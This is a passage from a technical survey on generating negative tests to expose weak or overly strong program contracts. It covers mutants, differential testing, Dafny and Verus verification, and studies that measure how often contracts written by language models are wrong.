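All of these methods produce inputs. Running a correct program on those inputs gives only correct outputs, so it provides only positive tests for the postcondition. For negative tests, a tool has to generate wrong outputs deliberately.

Prasetya and colleagues do this with Pynguin and Poodle, a tool that makes mutants of Python programs. Their procedure needs a program for the task and a reference contract:

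1. Insert a fault into the program to create a mutant.
2. Run Pynguin on the mutant to generate inputs.
3. Check each input with the reference precondition. Inputs that it rejects become negative tests for preconditions, and the rest become positive ones.
4. Run the mutant on the valid inputs and record its outputs.
5. Check each pair of output and input with the reference postcondition. Pairs that it rejects become negative tests for postconditions, and the rest become positive ones.

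Step 5 is necessary because a faulty program still gives the right answer on many inputs. If the tool treated every output of a mutant as wrong, the suite would reject correct contracts. A practical tool also needs a time limit, since a fault can make a loop run forever. Yang and colleagues stop each run after one second.

The findMax example shows how this exposes a contract that is too weak. As described earlier, the candidate postcondition "the result is in the list" passes a developer's three tests, whose inputs are [5, 2, 10], [-5, -2, -10] and [7]. Now replace ">" with "<" in the program, so that the mutant returns the minimum, and run it on the same lists:

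| Input | Mutant's output | Reference postcondition | Candidate `result in a` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 2, 10] | 2 | rejects | **accepts** |
| [-5, -2, -10] | -10 | rejects | **accepts** |
| [7] | 7 | accepts | accepts |

The reference rejects the pair (2, [5, 2, 10]) because 2 is smaller than 5, so the pair is a negative test. The candidate accepts it because 2 is in the list, and this one disagreement refutes the candidate. The developer's suite already contained the inputs and lacked only a wrong output.

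The same mutant would not refute every weak postcondition. A second candidate requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects 2 for [5, 2, 10] and -10 for [-5, -2, -10], as the reference does, so it passes. A different mutant, which starts from 0 instead of the first element, returns 0 for [-5, -2, -10]. The second candidate accepts this wrong answer and fails. The first candidate rejects it because 0 is not in the list, so a suite needs both mutants to refute both candidates.

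Some researchers use several sources of faults. Yang and colleagues first create mutants by automatically swapping operators and constants, for example "+" for "-" or 0 for 1. If they need more, they ask a language model for subtler faults, such as a loop that stops one element early. Xie and colleagues start by asking a language model for five plausible but flawed programs per problem. They keep a program only if it passes some of the positive tests and fails others, because one that fails every test is too obviously wrong to be informative.

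### Comparing two programs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. If one implementation of findMax returns 10 for [5, 2, 10] and another returns 2, at least one of them is wrong, because the list has only one maximum. The comparison alone does not show which, but if one program is a trusted reference, the difference is evidence that the other is wrong.

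Yang and colleagues label negative tests without a reference contract by running the reference program and a mutant on the same input. If the outputs differ, the mutant's output becomes a negative test. They collected ten of these tests for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks.

This shortcut is safe only if each input has exactly one correct output. Suppose the task is to return any position of 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from zero. The reference program might return 1 and the mutant 2. Both are right, but the comparison would label 2 as wrong, and the test would then reject a correct contract. A reference postcondition avoids this, because it accepts every position that holds 20.

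Some mutants always give the same output as the original program. If ">" becomes ">=" in findMax, the program also updates its answer when it reaches an equal number, but this leaves the value unchanged. Since this mutant never gives a wrong output, it can't yield a negative test. Such mutants also distort scores. Misu and colleagues describe a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. Two of its 33 mutants behave like the original, so even a postcondition that specifies every result exactly can reject only the other 31, for a score of 0.94.

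A mutant that matches the original on every input tried may be equivalent to it, or it may be faulty on an input the tool has not tried. Xie and colleagues drop a flawed program if it passes all the positive tests, so they may be dropping either kind. Generating more varied inputs can recover some of the faulty ones.

### Altering a correct output

A tool can also change a correct output directly, which takes little work and requires no mutants or other faulty programs. For each integer result, Misu and colleagues try up to five other values, such as the result plus or minus 1, plus or minus 2, and 0. If a task has a single correct answer, every altered value is wrong. A yes-or-no answer, however, allows only one wrong output per input.

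However, simple changes may not resemble the mistakes that a weak contract lets through. For [5, 2, 10], the altered outputs would be 8, 9, 11, 12 and 0. None of them is in the list, so the candidate "the result is in the list" rejects all five and survives, as it does for the developer's other two lists. The mutant that returns the minimum refuted this candidate at once. The altered outputs do refute the second candidate, which requires only that the result be large enough and so wrongly accepts 11 and 12.

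In *SpecRL*, a language model chooses wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, such as off-by-one errors and unusual cases. If it interprets the task correctly, it could propose 2 or 5 for [5, 2, 10]. Xie and colleagues instead get as many different wrong outputs as they can from the mutants, then use direct alterations as a last step.

Negative tests for preconditions are simpler, because they need only an invalid input. Misu and colleagues find such inputs by running the reference program and keeping those on which it crashes or does not finish. This method misses invalid inputs that don't make the program fail. For example, a search program written for sorted arrays may return an answer for the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] without error, and only a reference precondition would mark that array as invalid.

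### Which steps need a reference solution?

Generating inputs does not require a reference solution, but deciding what they prove usually does.

| Step | Reference solution needed? |
|---|---|
| Generate inputs at random or from seeds | No |
| Search for uncovered branches | No, any version of the program will do |
| Detect crashes and broken general rules | No |
| Detect that two programs disagree | No |
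| Decide which of the two is wrong | Yes |
| Separate valid inputs from invalid ones | Yes, usually a reference precondition |
| Supply the expected output of a positive test | Yes, usually a reference program |
| Insert a fault to create a mutant | No, any program for the task will do |
| Label a mutant's output as wrong | Yes, a reference postcondition, or a reference program if only one output is correct |

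When a reference contract supplies the labels, the program that the tool mutates does not have to be correct. Suppose a findMax function wrongly returns the minimum, and the mutation happens to fix it by changing "<" to ">". The reference contract accepts all the mutant's outputs, and they become positive tests. If the labels came from comparing outputs with those of the original program, correct outputs would be labeled wrong.

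A property-based test needs no reference program, but someone still has to write its property, which does the same job as a reference postcondition. A mistake in the property affects the check on every generated input.

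## Do generated tests catch wrong contracts that human tests accept?

In 2026, Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 language models to write contracts and judged the answers first with tests they had written by hand, then with generated tests as well. For Claude 3.7, the most successful model, 32 of the postconditions that passed the hand-written tests (9.6%) failed at least one generated test, even though the hand-written tests ran every branch of the programs.

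### The HEx experiment

Models may have seen the HumanEval problems during training, so Prasetya and colleagues adapted 40 of them into a set called HEx. For example, one HumanEval problem is to return all the numbers in a list that have no even digit, in sorted order. The HEx version adds an input k between 1 and 9, and the task is to return the numbers with a digit divisible by k (0 counts as divisible by any k), so a memorised answer to the original does not solve it.

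Every HEx task needs a postcondition, and 19 also need a precondition. The researchers gave each model a description of the program and a few examples but left out the code, so the model could not copy the code's faults into the contract. The model had to state the condition in English and then write it as a Python function that returns true or false. Because answers vary, the researchers sent each prompt to each model ten times, which produced 4,560 preconditions and 9,600 postconditions.

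A condition had to agree with the reference contract on every test. Most of the tests came from the Pynguin and Poodle procedure described earlier.

| | Hand-written tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| For preconditions | 162 | 1,383 |
| For postconditions | 603 | 1,662 |

Claude 3.7 wrote 400 postconditions, ten per task. The published figures imply that about 333 (83%) passed the hand-written tests and about 301 (75%) also passed the generated tests. The generated tests exposed wrong postconditions from other models too. The percentages for the open models, which anyone can download, are based on few cases because these models often returned long explanations or broken code instead of a working condition.

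None of the 24 models solved every task. Claude 3.7 was right in 78% of its attempts on average, and the best open models in 47%. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models write contracts. The 9.6% could be higher or lower with a better model, which would make fewer mistakes but perhaps subtler ones that hand-written tests are more likely to miss.

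### Contracts that were almost right

No model solved task 158, the search for the longest "stutter" described earlier. Some models counted any repeated character, not just letters, and this one misreading makes a postcondition too strong and too weak at the same time:

| Input | Output | Correct postcondition | Counts any character |
|---|---|---|---|
| ["hiii!", "woorld"] | "hiii!" | accepts | accepts |
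| ["a111", "woorld"] | "woorld" | accepts | **rejects** |
| ["a111", "woorld"] | "a111" | rejects | **accepts** |

The postconditions that Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 wrote for this task passed 93% of the tests and would have passed them all without the three that checked for letters. A high pass rate can therefore mean either that a contract is nearly right or that the suite has few tests of what the contract gets wrong. Prasetya and colleagues found these contracts readable and thought that an experienced programmer could easily fix them after seeing the failing tests.

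They credit Pynguin with the decisive tests for two other tasks, but not for this one. In Task 21, the outcome depended on floating-point rounding. Task 50 is to encode a string by shifting letters and digits by k places, replacing each run of spaces with a single dash, and leaving other symbols unchanged. One generated test contained a vertical tab, a control character that people rarely type. Some of Claude 3.7's postconditions failed only that test, because they treated the tab as a space and required a dash.

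Since only a generated test rejected these postconditions, they must be among the 32. The mistake is easy to make, because Python's `isspace` counts a vertical tab as a space. Few people would think to test a vertical tab, so this case shows the value of a tool that tries odd characters. But Prasetya and colleagues concede that the description is arguably ambiguous. If the user would have accepted a dash, the reference contract was wrong and the rejected postconditions were right.

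### More tests or a different author?

Prasetya and colleagues suggest that developers' tests are often biased and that automated tests carry no human bias. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of bias from the effect of running more tests. Each postcondition was checked against about 15 hand-written tests and about 42 generated ones, and under their rule an extra test can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. Another 1,662 hand-written tests by the same people might have exposed the same mistakes.

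A fairer comparison would use suites of equal size, for example by drawing 603 of the generated tests at random. It would also count any wrong postconditions that the generated tests accept and the hand-written tests reject, since the 9.6% covers only the reverse case. If such postconditions exist, running both suites would catch more wrong postconditions than running either alone.

The generated tests are also only partly independent, because Pynguin chose the inputs but a person wrote the reference contract that defined which outputs were correct. Prasetya and colleagues list mistakes in these contracts as a threat to their results. They tested the reference postconditions but accept that some could still be wrong.

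A model that misreads a task once may misread it in all ten attempts, so the 32 postconditions are not separate discoveries and could come from as few as four tasks. Prasetya and colleagues also warn that ten attempts may be too few for reliable results, and the results may differ in languages other than Python.

An earlier comparison produced a similar figure. Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions for the 164 original HumanEval problems and judged them with EvalPlus, an enlarged version of HumanEval with generated tests (about 775 per problem). They then compared the results with those from HumanEval's own, much smaller suite. With ten attempts per problem, 7% of GPT-4's apparent successes under the smaller suite were wrong acceptances. As with HEx, the generated suite was far larger, which weakens the comparison.

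Endres and colleagues also read 900 of the postconditions themselves. They found that even the large suite had wrongly accepted 1.1% of them, all for a single problem whose hundreds of tests did not cover some negative inputs.

### Weak contracts need wrong outputs

The expected outputs in the EvalPlus tests come from a correct program, so the tests are all positive and cannot expose a postcondition that is too weak. Endres and colleagues therefore also measured the share of faulty programs that each postcondition rejected.

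GPT-4 received only the description of each problem, with one of two prompts. One asked for a postcondition, and the models tended to try to capture the whole behaviour. The other asked for a simpler condition that captured only one aspect of it.

| Prompt | Correct on the tests | Faulty programs that a correct postcondition rejected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 85% |
| One aspect only | 77% | 52% |

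When only positive tests are used, the second prompt looks better partly because it produces weaker postconditions, which raises the pass rate. Among the 900 postconditions that Endres and colleagues read, all from this prompt, the most common element was a check on the result's type, for example that it is an integer. Postconditions with such a check rejected only 27% of the faulty programs on average, while those that set part of the result equal to another expression rejected 89%.

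*POSTCONDBENCH* applies the same idea to 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects, with the newer models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The positive tests are the projects' own and cover about 99% of the methods' lines. A set of postconditions counts as complete only if it also rejects every mutant of the method, with an average of about 24 mutants per method.

| Model | Passed the developers' tests | Also rejected every mutant |
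|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% |

About two-thirds of Claude's sets that passed the developers' tests therefore missed at least one mutant, as did nearly half of GPT-5's. These shares are much larger than the 9.6% in HEx, but the figures measure different things. The HEx tests already included handwritten wrong outputs, which the developers' tests in *POSTCONDBENCH* lack. *POSTCONDBENCH* also applies a strict standard, under which a set that rejects 23 of 24 mutants counts as incomplete.

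These results help to separate the effect of the kind of test from the effect of who wrote it. The benchmark keeps a mutant only if it fails the developers' tests, so those tests detect every mutant when used to test the program. Their inputs were good enough to reveal the faults, but they lacked the wrong outputs that would have exposed the weak contracts. Running the mutants on the same inputs supplied those outputs, which a developer could also have written by hand.

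The gap does not seem to depend on a few unusual mutants. When the researchers removed a random half of the mutants written by a language model, average completeness changed by less than 4% of its value. They also examined 50 cases in which a postcondition set missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the conditions constrained the return value too loosely, for instance by checking only its type or a broad range. In another 16%, the conditions left out part of an object's state, so a mutant could change a stored field without violating any of them.

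HEx consists of small functions, and longer functions appear to be harder. When Claude saw only the code, it produced a complete set in 39% of attempts for methods shorter than 20 lines, but in 8% for methods of 40 lines or more. Models were also less successful with methods that depended on other code in the project. Results from short, self-contained tasks may therefore underestimate how often contracts for ordinary software are wrong.

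### Two studies where extra tests found little

Yang and colleagues reached a different result with contracts in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs. Six models wrote contracts for the HumanEval problems, and 107 of these contracts passed every positive test. The ten negative tests per problem rejected none of the 107. Yang and colleagues conclude that contracts that pass a varied set of positive tests are usually precise enough, at least for simple programs.

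The stutter example shows how this could happen. When a model tries to specify the full behaviour and makes a mistake, the resulting contract may reject some correct outputs as well as accept some wrong ones, so it can fail a positive test before any negative test runs. A contract that deliberately checks little, such as a type check, accepts the correct outputs and so passes the positive tests.

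But the method may also explain the result. A Python condition can be checked by running it, whereas many Rocq conditions cannot run. So a language model had to prove that the contract accepted each output, and Rocq checked the proof. A negative test counted against a contract only if the model first judged that the contract accepted the wrong output and then proved it. If the model failed at either step, a contract that was too weak went undetected.

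Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest prover in the experiment, could prove every positive test for only 50 of the 164 reference contracts, even though experts had written and reviewed them. The 107 surviving contracts are therefore likely to be ones with easy proofs, which may also be the simplest and least likely to be wrong.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a few tests are not enough, because far fewer contracts passed all the positive tests than passed the first one. For contracts written by Gemini, the number fell from 100 to 46. But for the experts' contracts it fell from 124 to 50, a slightly larger share. Since the experts' contracts are presumably correct, most of the drop could reflect failed proofs rather than wrong contracts.

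*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) offers better evidence that existing tests can be enough. It compares contracts written by language models with expert solutions for 110 programs in Dafny, a language whose tools try to prove that a program meets its contract. Only four of the contracts (3.6%) had an edge-case fault that the original tests missed. Three had a precondition that was too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. Test cases that were expected to fail helped detect such faults.

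This figure is not directly comparable with the 9.6% in HEx, where the models received no feedback. The models in the Dafny study could revise failed attempts, so the tests influenced the contracts as well as checking them. Still, the Dafny result shows that a good suite of ordinary tests can leave few wrong contracts for extra tests to find.

### Faults in contracts written by people

Researchers used generated tests to look for faulty conditions before language models could write such conditions. An assertion is a yes-or-no condition at some point in a program, and one placed just before the program returns its result works like a postcondition. In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2018) describe a tool that searches Java assertions for both kinds of fault, using a method they first published in 2016.

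To find an assertion that is too strong, the tool turns it into a branch that runs only when the condition is false, and EvoSuite searches for an input that reaches the branch. In one example, a program returns x - y and the assertion requires the result to differ from x. The condition is false when x - y equals x, so the distance to the branch is the absolute value of y, and the search can move y towards 0. The tool reported the input x = 1057, y = 0, for which the assertion fails even though the program correctly returns 1057.

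To find an assertion that is too weak, the tool creates mutants, which are copies of the program with inserted faults. It then searches for an input on which a mutant changes a variable that the assertion could check, but the assertion's result stays the same. For example, a program returns the larger of two numbers, and its assertion requires the result to be at least as large as both. For the inputs -1 and -110, a mutant that returns -a instead of a gives 1, which satisfies the assertion. As with findMax, the assertion doesn't require the result to be one of the inputs.

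A person then corrects the assertion and runs the tool again, repeating this until it finds no more problems. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in the original experiments, this process raised the average mutation scores of two Java projects with hand-written contracts from 78.8% and 81.5% to 100%. The original contracts had therefore missed about a fifth of the mutants. The researchers used mutants both to guide the corrections and to score the results, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that the new assertions would detect every real fault.

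The gain was larger for assertions from Daikon, averaging 42 percentage points. Daikon runs a program's tests and infers conditions that held every time, so these conditions always pass those tests. In an example from Endres and colleagues, Daikon inferred from a statistics library's existing tests that a method's result must be close to 1.0 or 1.5. The method returns d / (d - 2) for any d above 2, so one new test with d = 4 gives 2.0 and refutes the condition.

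*OASIs* has no reference contract, so it treats the program's current behaviour as correct and leaves a person to decide whether a reported conflict is a fault in the assertion or in the program. The experiments also uncovered four real bugs in Apache Commons Math, a widely used Java library, which its developers then fixed. Changing the assertions to match the program would have hidden these bugs.

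In the original experiments, that person was the tool's main author. Jahangirova and colleagues later tested how well others could judge assertions without the tool. They asked 33 master's students and six professional developers to judge six assertions each as too strong, too weak or neither. Only 29% of the answers were correct, and 22% were "I don't know". Of the remaining answers, 37% were correct, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The professionals got about 47% right, compared with 25% for the students.

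The participants had not written the code and had only 30 to 45 minutes, so a program's developers might do better with their own contracts. But the participants also had an easier task, because they only had to compare each assertion with what the program did, not with what its users wanted. In a separate study with 29 other people, the tool's concrete counterexamples helped, but most assertions still had faults after correction. Those who used the tool fully corrected 33% of the assertions, compared with 21% for those who worked without it.

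A later tool, GAssert, rewrites assertions without a person's help. In *Evolutionary Improvement of Assertion Oracles*, Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) tested it on 34 Java methods and found its assertions comparable with those that people had improved, and sometimes better. According to *GAssert* (2021), the tool evolves two populations of candidate assertions, one selected mainly for few false alarms and the other for few missed faults. The resulting assertions raised no false alarms and missed 40% fewer faults than the Daikon assertions they started from. But without a person to say what the program should do, an assertion that correctly fails because of a bug looks like one that needs repair.

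## Does a machine-checked proof make testing the contract unnecessary?

So far, contracts have served as oracles, where a tool runs a program and checks its output against the contract. A verifier instead tries to prove, without running the program, that it satisfies the contract on every input the precondition allows, including inputs that no tester would think of. But the proof doesn't establish that the contract itself is right, so a wrong program can have a valid proof if its contract is wrong.

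### What a verifier proves

The Dafny language has a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, the precondition follows the word `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. Each verifier turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. The programmer usually has to help, for example by writing loop invariants, which are conditions that hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it.

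If the verifier accepts a program p, then for every input x:

if pre(x) is true, then post(p(x), x) is true.

Here pre and post are the conditions that somebody wrote down. The formula does not contain pre\* and post\*, the conditions that the user had in mind. The following Dafny program, adapted from an example by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, shows how far apart the two can be:

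```
predicate MaxCorrect(a: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method FindMax(a: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(a, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The program returns 0 for every list, including [5, 3, 7]. The postcondition requires only a non-negative number, so the proof succeeds.

A proof attempt can still reveal some mistakes in a contract. Suppose the program is correct and only the contract is wrong:

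| Fault in the contract | Result of verifying a correct program |
|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | The proof succeeds |
| Precondition too strong | The proof succeeds |
| Postcondition too strong | The proof fails, unless this program happens to meet the extra requirement |
| Precondition too weak | The proof fails, unless this program also handles the extra inputs |

The first two faults leave the verifier with less to prove. In the extreme case, the precondition "false" allows no inputs, so any program satisfies the contract. The other two faults give the verifier more to prove than the task requires. Agarwal and colleagues describe a contest problem which guarantees that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point. Two models left this guarantee out of the precondition. A correct solution relies on it, so a verifier could not have proved that solution correct.

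The proof also depends on nobody bypassing the verifier or changing the contract. An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, so Xie and colleagues run Verus with an option that forbids it. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked language models to write whatever a verifier needed for 303 C functions. In about 8% of cases, the resulting contracts did not preserve the intended behaviour.

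### Programs accepted without a postcondition

Researchers often report the share of programs that a verifier accepts. Vempaty and colleagues examined what this figure meant for a system that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In that system, a language model solves a Python task by writing a Dafny program, and software translates the program into Python after the verifier accepts it. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems.

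Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. On two other sets of programming problems, the share was about 90%.

Without a postcondition, Dafny proves only that a program is well formed and eventually stops, not that its answer is right. The model had copied the style of the example in its prompt, which was a method with no postcondition followed by a few runtime tests. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the use of acceptance rate as a measure rather than the system.

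Only 1,519 of the same 1,640 programs passed HumanEval's own tests, and 1,270 passed the enlarged suite with generated tests. At least 355 of the programs that Dafny had accepted, more than a fifth, therefore failed the enlarged suite.

Vempaty and colleagues also applied a stricter check, which requires at least one postcondition that mentions a predicate or function from a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed. This figure is easy to misread because the check depends on how a contract is written, not on what it means, and they note that it can reject a meaningful contract. A complete postcondition for `findMax` would fail if the programmer wrote it directly after `ensures`, while the useless `MaxCorrect` would pass if it came from the specification file. The 94.7% does not have this problem, since a missing postcondition leaves the result unconstrained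 regardless of how the contract is written.

They then tested their own system, which enforces the stricter check on every part of a program and translates the result into Rust:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures could have come from a weak contract, an error in the translation to Rust, a fault in the code that connects the program to the tests, or a mistake in the tests. The experiment does not show how often each occurred.

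A further check compared the contracts with the reference. Of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had a full proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) had a contract that passed this check. Most of the others probably have correct code and a wrong contract. Testing the code can't reveal this mistake, because the code works. The mistake would matter if somebody later rewrote the program and trusted a new proof against the old contract.

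### Weak contracts that experts had approved

The comparison relied partly on Post2Exe, a tool that Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest, their set of 1,006 programming-contest problems. Each problem comes with a contract, a Rust program and a Verus proof. A computer often can't run postconditions written for a verifier, because they contain phrases such as "for every position i". Post2Exe translates the postcondition into an ordinary program that can check the positions one by one. It then runs that program on wrong outputs, most of them from mutants. The median problem has 2,610 of these negative tests.

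Post2Exe could translate 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found that 60 of them (7.0%) accepted a wrong output. People had already reviewed all of them:

- Four experts wrote the contracts for the first 91 problems by hand and cross-checked one another's work.
- A coding agent wrote the rest. At least two of a team of six experts independently compared each contract with the problem description and recorded a verdict with reasons. If they disagreed, they discussed the problem until they reached a joint verdict.
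- The experts reviewed every corrected contract again.

The review of the agent's work averaged about seven minutes per problem and found 45 faulty contracts. Post2Exe found 60 that were still in the benchmark after that review. Each of the 60 had a proof, and an online judge had accepted its program.

One of the 60 belonged to LeetCode problem 34. The task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or to return [-1, -1] if the number is absent. For the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number 20, the correct answer is [1, 3], counting from zero. The original postcondition would also accept [-9, -8]:

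| Requirement | Why [-9, -8] satisfies it |
|---|---|
| If the number is absent, the result is [-1, -1] | 20 is present |
| If the first result is -1, the number is absent | The first result is -9 |
| If the first result is 0 or more, it is the number's first position | -9 is less than 0 |
| If the second result is 0 or more, it is the number's last position | -8 is less than 0 |

Each requirement looks sensible, but applies only under a condition that [-9, -8] does not meet, so a program that returned [-9, -8] whenever the number was present could have passed verification. The fix was to require each result to be either -1 or at least 0.

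The human reviewers caught a similar gap in another problem, where the answer is a pair of numbers if a solution exists and an empty list otherwise. The postcondition ruled out a pair when there was no solution but did not require a pair when there was a solution, so it always accepted an empty list.

Post2Exe could not translate the other 152 postconditions, so two reviewers examined those by hand and found 13 more that were too weak (8.6%), about the same rate as the tool found. The comparison is rough, because the 152 included a larger share of hard problems, but some of the tool's success may come simply from checking the contracts again. The results therefore do not show that generated tests are better than expert reviewers. Generated tests do reduce the work of that second check, at least for the contracts that the tool can run. Altogether, 132 of the 1,006 contracts needed correction,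 and Xie and colleagues do not guarantee that the rest are free of errors.

Problem 34 also shows why counting verified programs can reward weak contracts. When Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a contract, a program and a proof, it wrote a correct search, but its postcondition required only that the result have two entries. Verus accepted the proof, and the program passed every positive test. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger contract but failed to prove that its program satisfied it. A count of verified programs would put Claude ahead on this problem, although its proof establishes almost nothing about the answer.

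### Attacks written by competitors

The negative tests for VeriContest came from software, while Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from people. They built 581 tasks from Codeforces problems, in which a model has to write a Verus contract from the problem description. Each contract is then tested on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. The models could try their contracts on three sample tests while working, but all three were positive.

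| Model | Passed all positive tests | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex contracts that passed every positive test failed a negative one, compared with about 6% for Gemini. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the results show how much a score can depend on negative tests. In the Rocq experiment described earlier, by contrast, negative tests rejected no contracts. That experiment depended on a model's proofs, whereas Agarwal and colleagues could usually run the contract.

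In one task, the program receives two numbers and must split all the integers from the first to the second into pairs that share no divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only forbade pairs of two even numbers. Every correct pair meets this condition, so no correct output could expose the mistake. But for the integers from 3 to 6, the postcondition accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), even though 3 divides both 3 and 6.

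The model could often solve the problems for which it had written faulty contracts. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 such problems and asked GPT-5.3-Codex for a Python program instead. It solved 153 of them (82%). VeriContest found a similar gap for GPT-5.5, which wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct contract for 57.2%. However, 72% of the failed contracts in VeriContest had syntax errors, so much of that gap reflects difficulty with the Verus language.

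The wrong pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6) came from a "hack", a competitor's attack on another competitor's solution. Each hack can supply several tests:

1. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition must reject it too.
2. If the input is valid, the precondition must accept it, and Codeforces runs the attacked program on it.
3. If the program's output is wrong, the postcondition must reject it. If the output is right, the postcondition must accept it.

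The wrong outputs therefore came from real human mistakes, on inputs that other people had chosen to reveal them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these attacks exposed faults that the official tests missed.

In HEx, generated tests caught wrong contracts that hand-written tests had accepted. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the tests that made the difference came from people, so generated tests should not be ranked above human ones in general. A test's purpose seems to matter more than who wrote it. A hack and a mutant both supply a plausible wrong answer, which a developer's ordinary tests lack. Agarwal and colleagues did not try generated wrong outputs on the same contracts, so it is unclear whether mutants would have found as many faults. Most software has no competitors trying to break it, so generated attacks may be the only kind available.

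Agarwal and colleagues calculated how often a random selection from their test suite would have caught the contracts that failed the whole suite. A few dozen tests of each kind were usually enough. The calculation covers only faults that the full suite could find, so it does not measure how many the suite missed.

### Can a model judge the contract instead?

A simpler method is to show a language model the problem description and the contract and ask whether they match. This requires no tests and no runnable version of the contract. Agarwal and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.3-Codex, which judged 527 of its own contracts:

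| | Passed all tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved 49 of the 191 contracts that had failed a test, or 26%. It was the same model that had written the contracts, so it may have repeated its own misreadings, and a different model might do better. The judge also rejected 26 contracts that had passed the tests. These rejections may be mistakes, but some could reflect real faults that the tests missed.

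*AuXSpec* shows that faults can get past both tests and model judges. It describes 3,037 programming problems with contracts in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each contract has two versions of its postcondition, one for proofs and one that a computer can run on tests. All the contracts passed the tests and a set of model judges. The researchers then tried to prove that the two versions agree, and found errors in 31 problems. In 19 of these, the error was in the version for proofs, which the tests had never run.

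An expert also reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings shared by both versions of the postcondition, so a proof that the versions agree can't reveal them. In VeriContest, tests found faults that reviewers had missed, and here a reviewer found faults that tests had missed, but in each case the later method could find only the faults that the earlier one had left.

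### Why one set of ordinary tests was enough

The Dafny study described earlier reached a more favourable conclusion about existing tests. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* that the original test suites reliably exposed wrong or incomplete contracts.

These suites contained few wrong outputs, and ordinary positive tests can't expose a postcondition that is too weak. The difference lies in how Dafny used them. A test for findMax in this style would be:

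```
var r := FindMax([5, 3, 7]);
assert r == 7;
```

Dafny tries to prove the test's assertion instead of running the test, and it uses only the contract of `FindMax`, not the body. The weak `MaxCorrect` implies only that r is not negative, so the proof fails. The correct postcondition implies that r is in the list and at least as large as 5, 3 and 7, so r must be 7.

This test checks that the contract rules out every answer except 7, whereas an ordinary positive test checks only that it accepts 7. For this input, a single line replaces a separate negative test for every possible wrong answer. The call also tests whether the precondition is too strong, because Dafny has to prove that the precondition allows [5, 3, 7]. The tests therefore target the two kinds of fault that a proof of the program always misses.

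One example repeats the mistake from LeetCode problem 34. A search function should return a position of a number in an array, or -1 if the number is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that also allowed any result below -1. Dafny verified the function, but it could not prove a test's assertion that searching for 2 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns 1, because the contract also allowed results such as -9. Among 165 failed attempts by this model, Faria and colleagues found seven in which the program verified but the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition.

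The same mechanism explains how 94.7% of accepted programs could lack a postcondition in the system that Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt. The tests in that system used `expect` instead of `assert`. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs but assumes it is true during the proof. If the tests had used `assert`, Dafny could not have proved that the result was 7, because a method without a postcondition provides no information about its result.

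The four faulty contracts that the original tests missed each had a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong. In one, the description required a non-empty array and the contract did not, but the program could handle an empty array, so the proof succeeded. Another contract required the program to return the first position of a number, although the description allowed any position. The program happened to return the first one. The test asserted that the result was either 0 or 3, which was still provable from a contract that allowed only 0.

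To catch such faults, Faria and colleagues added statements that Dafny should fail to prove, such as the claim that the result must be 0. If Dafny proves the claim, the contract is too strong. If Dafny accepts a call with an invalid input, the precondition is too weak. With this feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts.

Other conditions in the study also helped. The programs averaged about 23 lines, and many came from a well-known set of beginners' exercises. The researchers had refined the test suites by hand to serve as oracles for contracts, so the tests were better suited to the job than those of an ordinary project. The tests had also helped to shape the contracts.

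Testing a contract by proof also takes extra work. More than half of the programs needed hints for the verifier, especially in the tests. For example, to prove that 10 is not prime, Dafny may need a hint stating that 10 is divisible by 2. A failed assertion can therefore mean either that the contract is too weak or only that the verifier needs another hint, and someone has to find out which.

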